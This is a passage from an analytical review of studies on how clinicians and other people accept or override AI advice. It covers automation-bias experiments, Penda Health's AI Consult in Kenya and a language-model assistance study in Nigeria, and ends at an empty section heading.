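Kahn and colleagues also conclude that rejecting good advice was much more common than accepting bad advice. They classify 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's as algorithm aversion. Since only about half of the advice was correct, this would mean both groups rejected around 90% of the correct recommendations. The figure is probably this high because they counted every round in which someone kept their first answer after correct advice, even if that answer already agreed with the advice.

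A rough correction is possible if participants' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, which was 77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public. Looking only at advice that contradicted the first answer then gives:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 10% | 35% |
| Rejected right advice | 51% | 80% |

The practice rounds had no time limit, so the true figures could be quite different. But participants probably did reject good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, since they mostly stuck with their first answers.

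The cadets' advantage is harder to explain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were all at one American academy. The cadets also did much better when practicing the task. The adjusted analysis accounts for that, but no experiment has compared trained cadets with similar untrained ones.

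Differences between tasks must explain some of the remaining spread. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could check the advice simply by comparing the shapes of the wings and tail with a guide. Likewise, participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught most wrong digits but few errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules to spot.

People sometimes follow wrong advice about military targets. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a simulation in which participants classified people in images as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a random opinion. Participants were mostly accurate at first, but they reversed their answers in most cases where the robot disagreed.

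Early experience may matter too. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one of varying accuracy. Beck and colleagues found no such effect from the first three suggestions, but three may be too few to build much trust.

AI advice can also influence experts' judgements considerably while rarely overturning them. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 in the experts' final answers, compared with 0.55 for their own earlier estimate. If a wrong AI estimate moved an expert from 60% to 45%, the shift did not count as automation bias because the answer was still above the 25% threshold. A shift from 26% to 24% could count, even though estimates made two weeks apart might differ that much without any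 advice.

Time pressure made the errors larger but no more frequent. Experts overturned 19 correct judgements with a ten-second countdown and 19 without it. Their answers in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. These averages come from few cases, and a countdown differs from the pressure of a full day's work.

The pathology results are also less favourable to the AI than the low rate suggests. The experts' average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points with the AI's help. But when experts moved an estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI, the change was wrong 38 times and right 29 times. A hospital that used the estimates only to decide which samples to send for DNA testing might therefore have gained nothing from the AI.

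### Warning people about errors

An organisation can warn its staff that the AI makes mistakes. A general warning is easy to give, but it applies equally to right and wrong recommendations, so it may raise *f* as well as *h*.

Kahn and colleagues in effect tested a mild warning by describing some recommendations as coming from an extensively tested source and others as coming from one still undergoing extensive testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The description made virtually no difference to how often members of the public changed their answers. These rates combine right and wrong advice, and the description was unrelated to the advice's accuracy, so the results show that cadets heeded the warning but not that it improved their decisions.

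General training did not prevent errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, where all 44 physicians had taken the 20-hour course. The course may still have helped, but the trial could not measure this because it included no untrained physicians.

The same group then tested a warning specific to each case, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two trained physicians diagnosed six invented patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again put serious errors in three of the recommendations. A random half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. Beside each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

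The result is promising, but the design made the errors easier to flag. The researchers had inserted them, so other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may well make the same mistake and give it a green light. Physicians who trusted the light would then have less reason to check. A better test would use errors that ChatGPT actually makes and measure how often the light is green when the advice is wrong.

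The trial also combined the general figure with the case-by-case signal, so it can't separate their effects. The signal is probably more useful, because it can direct a physician's attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. In the heart-sound experiment, a general accuracy figure may have done harm, because it stayed at 96% while the system failed.

### Choosing from a narrowed set of actions

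With an ordinary recommendation, people have to decide when to trust the AI, and most of these experiments suggest that they do this poorly. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) instead used an AI to remove the actions it rated worst, and the person had to choose from the rest.

The size of the set determines how much control the person has. A set with one action is full automation, and a set with every action leaves the person without help. The best size is somewhere in between if the AI and the person are good at different things. Let *c* be the share of sets that contain the right action, and *q* the share of those in which the person picks it. Then:

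final accuracy = *c* × *q*

Suppose an AI's first choice is right 80% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. If a set of three actions contains the right one in 96% of cases (*c*), and the person picks it in 88% of those cases (*q*), the person is right 84% of the time, more often than either is alone. A larger set would raise *c* but probably lower *q*, because it would contain more wrong actions.

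Straitouri and colleagues tested the method with 1,600 people playing a game about containing wildfires. They used an algorithm that tries different set sizes and moves towards those that produce the best scores. Players with narrowed choices did about 30% better than unaided players and more than 2% better than the AI playing alone, even though the AI was far better than the unaided players.

The gain over the AI is small but notable, because combinations of people and AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The restriction seems important, because when physicians in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues saw options to consider but could still choose any treatment, they did about as well as physicians without advice.

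With this restriction, nobody can correct the AI when the right action is missing from the set. In the example above, this happens in 4% of cases, and *h* is zero for those cases. That is acceptable in a wildfire game, but a hospital would probably want to let doctors choose an excluded treatment. Doctors would then again have to judge when the AI was wrong, and some would choose a treatment outside the set when the right one was in it.

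Developers can estimate *c* from a held-out evaluation set, but to estimate *q* they have to test the narrowed choices with people.

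## Language-model advice to clinicians in Kenya

In Kenya, researchers have studied a language model's advice, including its mistakes, in ordinary consultations, whereas experiments with planted errors use recordings or invented patients. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced a system called AI Consult in February 2024.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree but diagnoses and prescribes independently. A team of officers may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask. The officer decides first, and AI Consult then reviews what the officer has written and comments on it. The officer reviews the comment and can override AI Consult by keeping a plan that it recommended changing.

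### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025. The officer types notes into an electronic record with separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. Each time the officer moves on from a field, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

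A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan or leave it alone without anyone else's approval. If the officer changes something, the model rereads the notes and returns a new colour.

In one case, a clinical officer diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test also showed anaemia. After a red alert about the anaemia, the officer added it to the diagnosis. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest, where she heard signs of a heart defect that a specialist later confirmed.

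Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the advice right. It first called the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early design, acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, which triggered a new check of the unfinished notes and often another red alert.

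The thresholds between colours are written instructions to the model, with examples of each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, count as red. Penda made the instructions more lenient about incomplete medical histories because frequent red alerts about them risked alert fatigue. The instructions are easy to edit, but the effect of an edit is hard to predict, so each revision needs testing on real notes.

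### The audit and the review of 1,469 records

The first version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Penda's staff tried it on representative cases before the launch, then audited 100 random cases from its early use. They scored the advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Sixty-four cases scored 5, 21 scored 4, 14 scored 3, and one had too few notes to assess. None of the 99 assessed cases had harmful advice, so by the rule of three, the true rate of harmful advice is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

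A larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher rate. A panel of Kenyan doctors assessed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). They classed the concern as major in 37 of those.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful during the audit, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. Penda's own staff did the audit and may have used a more forgiving standard. If they objected only to the kind of advice that the later panel classed as a major concern, the chance of finding none rises to about 8%.

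The panel also rated 99% of the advice as consistent with local guidelines. Only 14 responses were inconsistent, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones followed the guidelines. A developer who scored the model only on agreement with guidelines would have missed most of the harmful advice. Some of the model's other errors came from unfamiliarity with the setting. For example, it interpreted "FGC", the officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

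Officers kept harmful advice out of the final notes in 48 of the 115 visits, a correct-override rate *h* of 42%. They adopted it fully in 25 visits and partly in the other 42. Penda's follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

Officers also ignored a lot of good advice. They left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. The panel had safety concerns about the original notes in 547 visits, and the advice led officers to reduce the risk in only 118 of these (22%). In 362 visits, officers kept a risky plan even though the model had given helpful guidance.

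Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%), but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When the researchers rechecked the 37 major cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. Officers who left the notes unchanged after such an omission were counted as following harmful advice, but those who did so after good advice were counted as ignoring it. A general habit of leaving notes alone could therefore produce much of the gap.

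The reviewed visits were also unusual, because the researchers included only those in which the officer had asked for the most detailed of four kinds of feedback. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind made up just 15% of requests.

Officers' ratings did little to reveal harmful advice. In 2024 they rated 31% of AI Consult's responses, 99.5% of them positively. Some officers told Obong'o and colleagues that they used the tool only for complex or unclear cases, which excludes cases where an officer is confident but wrong. By September 2024, officers were using it in nearly half of all visits, and Penda then rebuilt it to run automatically in every visit.

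### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode, so Penda knew which alerts they would have received.

Penda's managers concentrated on the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the notes was red. It is roughly an override rate for red alerts, although it also counts alerts that officers never noticed.

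The baseline for this number came from shadow mode, in which officers did not see the alerts. Some red alerts clear even when nobody sees them, for instance because the officer fills in a missing detail later. A low rate among officers who saw the alerts would therefore be hard to interpret without the rate among those who did not.

In the first weeks, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so displaying the alerts made almost no difference. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that officers often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important they were. The alerts also had little effect because the software slowed down when many officers used it at once, and because some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

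Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. In March it began pressing officers to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached officers weekly, and training sessions used real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Managers also sent each officer their own left-in-red rate and their decile among colleagues. Many officers were surprised by where they ranked.

The rate among officers with AI Consult fell to 20%, while the shadow-mode rate stayed at about 40%. Coaching may not explain all of this drop, because Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable. The data also cannot separate the effect of coaching from the effect of the comparison with peers. Among officers, the rate at the 10th percentile fell from 20% to zero, but the rate at the 90th rose again towards the end, perhaps because those officers had lost interest.

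Officers also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% with AI Consult and stayed at 45–50% without it. Officers may have been giving better care, or they may have learned to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts.

A drawback of shadow mode was that the software recorded warnings no one could act on. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer in the shadow-mode group, and the model had logged several red alerts recommending closer examination. An infant with low oxygen died in the other group despite red alerts recommending oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

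The 12 safety reports filed during the rollout included these deaths. Korom and colleagues found no report in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. But staff file such reports when they notice a problem, so harm that nobody connected with the consultation could have gone unreported.

### Error rates in the rollout

To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group the officer was in. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The reported reductions for March and April imply roughly these error rates:

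| Part of the visit | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are net figures, so they include any errors that the advice caused. In February, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% and could have been due to chance. The difference between that reduction and the later 13% is only borderline statistically significant.

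The whole rollout covered about 39,600 visits. The published total is 39,849, but the paper's two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's article seems to have swapped two digits in one group's size.

UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warns that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. A treatment error in more than half of visits does seem high. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But random disagreement would tend to hide a real improvement rather than create a false one.

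More worryingly, AI Consult may have improved the notes more than the care. By the end of the study, officers who used it wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Raters could judge only the notes, so an officer who did the same examination but described it more fully would have scored better. The largest reduction in errors was in history and examination, where fuller notes would matter most.

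When language models rather than physicians rated the visits, the reduction in treatment errors rose to 19% or 22%, depending on the model. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Officers had been revising their notes to satisfy one language model, and another then graded those notes.

The physicians' ratings also provide a test of the colours. The table gives the share of visits with an error in each part, according to the model's last response on that part:

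| Part of the visit | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours give information about diagnosis and treatment but none about tests. Green means the model flagged no concerns, yet physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where treatment was marked green, so an officer who relies on the green tick will make errors of omission.

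Patients did not clearly benefit. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call. Officers with AI Consult also spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it. OpenAI, which sells the model, funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

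### The randomised trial

A separate trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, began four days after the rollout ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly gave 52 of 103 officers access to AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. A treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

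Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the difference was not significant (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw result. Adjusting may well be right, because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. But an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

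The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Many officers had just used AI Consult in the rollout. Some of them presumably joined the control group and kept what they had learned, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

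Officers with AI Consult again wrote better notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts found the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high. However, the software let officers copy its suggestions into the notes. The researchers also found no clear difference in specific actions, such as prescribing antibiotics for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure, though those comparisons included few patients. Officers with AI Consult did spend about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, more than the four cents the model cost.

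The researchers describe AI Consult as safe because reviewers linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to it. By the rule of three, finding no linked events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,600, or about 250 serious events a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The true number may be zero, but the trial was too small to show that.

### What officers did with unsafe advice

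The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe to some degree. A flow diagram in the paper traces what officers did with each kind:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate (494) | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate (424) | 50 | 298 | 76 |
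| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate (31) | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate (11) | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Officers fully followed nine of the 42 unsafe recommendations, partly followed 16, and rejected 17. About 60% of the unsafe recommendations therefore affected the officer's decision, almost the same share as in the 2024 review.

The officers' selectivity depends on what counts as an override. If only complete rejection counts, *h* was 40% (17 of 42) and the mistaken-override rate *f* was 22% (206 of 918), so officers were nearly twice as likely to reject unsafe advice as safe advice. If partial following also counts, *h* was 79% and *f* was 80%, so officers were not selective. The first definition excludes cases where officers removed the dangerous part of a recommendation, and the second counts every small adaptation of good advice as a mistake. The published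 counts do not separate these cases.

Overall, officers followed 19.5% of the recommendations fully and 57.3% partly. The panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified:

| Officer's response | Decisions | Judged unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 15 (8%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 487 (85%) |
| Not followed | 232 | 214 (92%) |

The panel thus mostly faulted officers for following too little of the advice. It seems to have judged their decisions largely by the quality of that advice. It found 180 decisions to follow the advice fully to be justified, and officers had fully followed exactly 180 recommendations that it rated as safe. It accepted 18 rejections, and officers had rejected 17 recommendations that it rated as unsafe.

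An officer may have had good reasons that were not recorded in the notes, such as a patient who could not afford a test. The panel had also read the model's advice, which may have influenced its view of what the officer should have done. The 71.6% therefore probably overestimates how often officers made a real mistake, although many clearly ignored useful warnings.

### Pressure to clear red alerts

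The trial's figures support Penda's decision to press officers to follow red alerts. If officers had followed every red alert they rejected, patients would have received 206 more pieces of safe advice and 17 more pieces of unsafe advice, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Patients would have been better off overall unless an unsafe recommendation does, on average, more than about 12 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

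But safe advice is not always useful. Njeri told NPR that about half the recommendations helped, while the rest were less helpful but seldom wrong. In the rollout, physicians found no diagnostic error in 54% of the visits where the model's last response on the diagnosis was red. In many of those visits, ignoring the alert probably did little harm. The average safe recommendation may therefore help only a little, and the harm from a few dangerous ones could outweigh that benefit.

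The left-in-red rate is also a poor measure of whether officers use the advice well, because it treats the model as the reference answer:

| Red alert | Officer's response | Usual effect on the left-in-red rate | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Changes the plan | Lowers it | Better |
| Right | Keeps the plan | Raises it | Error remains |
| Wrong | Changes the plan | Lowers it | May introduce an error |
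| Wrong | Keeps the plan | Raises it | Error avoided |

A correct override looks the same as a careless one. One officer complained that prescribing an injection triggered a red alert even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If the officer was right, keeping the injection was good care, but it would have worsened the officer's position among colleagues.

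An officer who never leaves an alert in red has stopped overriding the model on its most serious alerts. The median officer with AI Consult saw 395 patients during the rollout, and about 40% of visits began with a red response. If 4.2% of those responses were unsafe, as in the trial, the officer would have received six or seven unsafe red alerts. Clearing all of them would usually mean acting on bad advice, although an officer can sometimes clear an alert by adding an explanation to the notes.

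Nobody has measured whether the pressure weakened officers' ability to reject bad advice. The correct-override rate was 42% in the 2024 review, before Penda introduced red alerts and peer rankings, and 40% in the trial. The similar rates are mildly reassuring, but the two studies tested different versions of AI Consult and defined bad advice differently. The trial included only 42 unsafe recommendations, so its true rate could be from about 27% to 56%. It also added no incentives for officers to follow the advice, so it did not directly test Penda's earlier campaign.

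Penda could keep the coaching but have coaches challenge only mistaken overrides. Officers could give a reason when they leave an alert in red, and experts could review a random sample of these overrides to identify the mistaken ones. The experts would also need to sample alerts that officers had cleared, because a review of only the visits left in red would miss those in which an officer accepted unsafe advice.

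## Language-model advice to health workers in Nigeria

The experts who judged AI Consult's advice in Kenya worked from the officers' notes and never met the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where a physician also examined every patient. The researchers could therefore compare judgements made from notes with those of a physician who had seen the patient.

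The advice went to community health extension workers. They have a three-year diploma and train mainly for outreach, maternal health and basic care, but in understaffed public clinics they are often the only provider a patient sees.

### Two plans for each patient

The health worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a plan covering the diagnosis, tests and drugs. The software sent the notes to a language model and instructed it to reply briefly, as a supervising doctor would, and to recommend tests only when they were critical. The health worker read the reply and could revise the plan. The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the trial's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025).

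Neither version of the health worker's plan affected the patient's care, because a physician saw the patient next, made an independent diagnosis and gave the treatment. Later, usually that evening or the next day, the physician rated both versions without knowing which one came after the model's advice.

Between 30 January and 26 May 2025, 21 health workers saw 660 patients. The software was supposed to label the two versions of each patient's plan A and B at random, but until 25 February a fault caused it to label the unassisted version A every time. Physicians always read A first and tended to judge the first plan more harshly, so the fault would have biased their ratings in favor of the assisted plans. The researchers discarded the physicians' ratings from those weeks, which left 491 patients in the blinded part of the study. They kept all 660 for comparisons that did not depend on the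 ratings.

After receiving the advice, health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. They said the advice had helped them give better care in 95% of cases, and reported an error in only 0.5%. But when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question said the advice had contained errors. They may have rarely reported errors during the study because they had to write an explanation each time.

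### Four yardsticks

Abaluck and colleagues measured the quality of the plans in four ways:

- The examining physician said whether each plan contained errors and estimated how much healthy time the patient would lose by following it. For scale, an unnecessary antibiotic costs an adult about two and a half hours, and untreated malaria about nine weeks.
- The researchers compared the drugs and diagnoses in each plan with those in the physician's own plan, after grouping similar ones together.
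- Patients with relevant symptoms had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered them. Only women and girls aged seven or over had the urine test, and only adults had the anaemia test.
- Three academic doctors with postgraduate training in family medicine read the notes for 59 patients, two doctors per patient. They also had the physician's notes and the test results.

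The table gives one result from each:

| Yardstick | What it counted | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining physician | Plans with an error | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Agreement with the physician's plan | Plans lacking a drug that the physician prescribed | 65.6% | 64.2% |
| Laboratory tests | Wrong treatment decisions for the three conditions | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Academic reviewers (59 selected patients) | Plans with an error | 63.4% | 47.6% |

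Only the last difference is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the first runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so the results are consistent with a small improvement but not a large one.

In the physicians' ratings, the share of plans that lacked a necessary drug fell by 2.5 percentage points, and the share that lacked necessary care instructions fell by 2.2. But the number of tests they considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. The share of very harmful plans may have fallen by about one point, though the evidence is borderline. The physicians thought the two plans equally harmful in 51% of cases, and in the rest they preferred the assisted plan only slightly more often than the unassisted one.

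Prejudice against AI does not explain these ratings, because physicians who guessed which plan was assisted gave better ratings to the plans they believed were assisted. Their guesses were right 58% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) named four main outcomes in their pre-analysis plan before the study began. Three came from the physicians' ratings and one from the laboratory tests, and none improved significantly.

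The laboratory tests also provide a check on everyone's decisions about whom to test:

| Condition | Patients with a positive result | Tested under the unassisted plan | Tested under the assisted plan | Tested by the physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With the model's advice, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, and each set found one extra case. Testing everyone with relevant symptoms for anaemia would have had a better yield. But the advice did reduce excessive malaria testing. Without it, health workers would have tested more than half of the patients for malaria, although the study took place in the dry season, when the disease is rare.

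The one malaria case that the assisted plans lost came from a misunderstanding. The model's advice was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan.

### Why the reviewers and physicians disagreed

The reviewers saw only 59 patients, and not typical ones. The researchers chose cases in which the physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The fair comparison is therefore with the physicians' ratings of the same 59:

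| | Academic reviewers | Examining physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change with advice | −16 points | −4 points |
| Unassisted plans with a risk of long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change with advice | −8 points | −7 points |
| How much more often they judged the assisted plan less harmful | +25 points | −7 points |

None of the physicians' differences is statistically significant. On long-term harm, the two groups saw almost the same improvement, and the physicians' result may have missed significance only because there were fewer ratings. The gap in the second row could also be due to chance, but the gap in the last row is harder to dismiss. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50.

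The two groups also disagreed about individual plans. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.06 on whether a plan would cause short-term harm, and between 0.20 and 0.29 on which plan was better.

When the researchers read the cases themselves, much of the disagreement seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. In the paper's sample of the model's advice, the patient had a painful leg joint and blood pressure of 163/107. The model's first recommendation was to measure the pressure again and treat it if it stayed high. The researchers had instructed the model to give high blood pressure low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, so it may not have followed its instructions.

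The reviewers gave plans more credit for this kind of advice than the physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better. The physicians had talked to the patients, and may have doubted that someone who came about a sore leg would take blood-pressure tablets for years. The study can't show who was right, because no patient received the assisted plan and nobody followed the patients for long enough.

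### Reference answers from written records

Many held-out evaluation sets for medical AI consist of old patient notes, with reference answers from experts who read them. Abaluck and colleagues argue that such experts can judge whether a plan fits the notes but can't know what the person who wrote them missed. If a health worker never asks about pain on urination, the notes contain no sign of an infection, and the model and the expert will both miss it.

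Experts who see only the notes a model was given can considerably overrate it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes omit a symptom that would change the right action, and a model recommends the action that fits the notes 90% of the time. The experts would score it at 90%. But in the 200 incomplete cases, the action that fits the notes is wrong for the patient, so the model is right in only about 720 cases, or 72%. A better model that asked about the missing symptom might score lower, because the experts would see no reason for the question.

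The researchers tested how much the health workers' notes had limited the quality of the model's advice. They took each unassisted plan, replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's, and ran the model again. Its recommendations about tests improved. Those that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's rose from 37 to 47 per 100 patients, and those that would have moved it further away fell from 49 to 42. Its recommendations about drugs hardly changed. Incomplete notes were therefore part of the problem with the model's advice, but probably not most of it.

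There is also some evidence against attributing the reviewers' preference to the records. The researchers had another language model, GPT-5, rate the harm from the plans in the blinded sample. Like the reviewers, GPT-5 had no contact with the patients, but its ratings showed only a small and insignificant improvement, as the physicians' did. It also predicted short-term harm from 96% of the unassisted plans, compared with 52% for the physicians. The reviewers' preference may therefore be due as much to their views on blood pressure, or to the choice of 59 cases, as to working from notes.

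In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues similarly found better-rated notes but no significant difference in treatment failures. A developer who relies on notes could check for this problem by having a second clinician examine a random sample of the patients. The developer would then score the model against that clinician's answers and against answers from the notes, and compare the two scores.

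### Which recommendations health workers followed

The study also tested whether health workers could pick out the better recommendations. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 list every change the model recommended to a health worker's unassisted plan and label each as moving the plan closer to the physician's, further from it, or neither. GPT-5 then compared the health worker's plans from before and after the advice to decide which recommendations the worker had followed.

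The model recommended an average of 3.75 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and 12% had no clear direction. Health workers followed 34% of the recommendations. Of the changes they made, 58% moved the plan closer to the physician's, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. The researchers therefore call the health workers only slightly better than chance.

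The same data give the share of each kind of recommendation that health workers followed:

| Recommendation about | Closer to physician, per 100 patients | Followed | Further away, per 100 patients | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 49 | 52% | 43 | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 37 | 48% | 49 | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 36 | 34% | 16 | 11% |
| History and examination | 73 | 24% | 22 | 23% |
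| All | 198 | 37% | 132 | 34% |

If "closer" counts as right and "further away" as wrong, the correct-override rate *h* was 66% and the mistaken-override rate *f* was 63%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

But health workers were more selective about some kinds of recommendation than the overall figures suggest. For prescriptions, *h* was 65% and *f* was 48%, a gap too large to put down to chance. Health workers were also selective about advice to patients, but hardly at all about tests. The overall gap is small partly because many of the good recommendations were to ask or examine something further, and health workers seldom followed those. Or perhaps they asked the question but didn't write down the answer, which GPT-5 would have counted as ignoring the recommendation.

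The health workers' overrides may even have been useful for prescriptions and tests, where the stakes were highest. For every 100 patients, the model made 92 recommendations that would have moved the plan away from the physician's and 86 that would have moved it closer. Following all of them would have made the plans slightly worse by this standard. Health workers rejected 55 of the first kind and 43 of the second, so the recommendations they accepted made the plans slightly better overall.

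That conclusion depends on GPT-5's labels, which may be unreliable, and the paper doesn't report that people checked them. According to the labels, health workers' changes to prescriptions were mostly towards the physician's plan. But when the researchers compared the plans directly, the assisted plans had slightly more drugs that the physician had not prescribed (about 5 more per 100 patients) and no significant reduction in missing drugs. The two results could both be true, because the direct comparison doesn't count some changes, such as a corrected dose.

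In earlier slides from September 2025, again with the same title, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) reported 2.83 recommended changes per patient instead of 3.75. They also counted the differences between the health worker's plan and the physician's, about 3.7 per patient. The model had made a relevant recommendation about fewer than 10% of these differences, and the health worker had followed it for about 3% of them. If that count is right, the model's main failing was that it rarely commented on what the physician would have changed, and better filtering by health workers could not have fixed that.

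The pre-analysis plan included a more direct test, in which the academic doctors would read the model's advice and judge whether it contained mistakes and whether a mistake had made the health worker's plan worse. The paper reports no results from this test, which would have shown how often health workers followed advice that a doctor considered wrong, rather than advice that merely differed from the physician's plan.

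### The physician as a standard, and other limits

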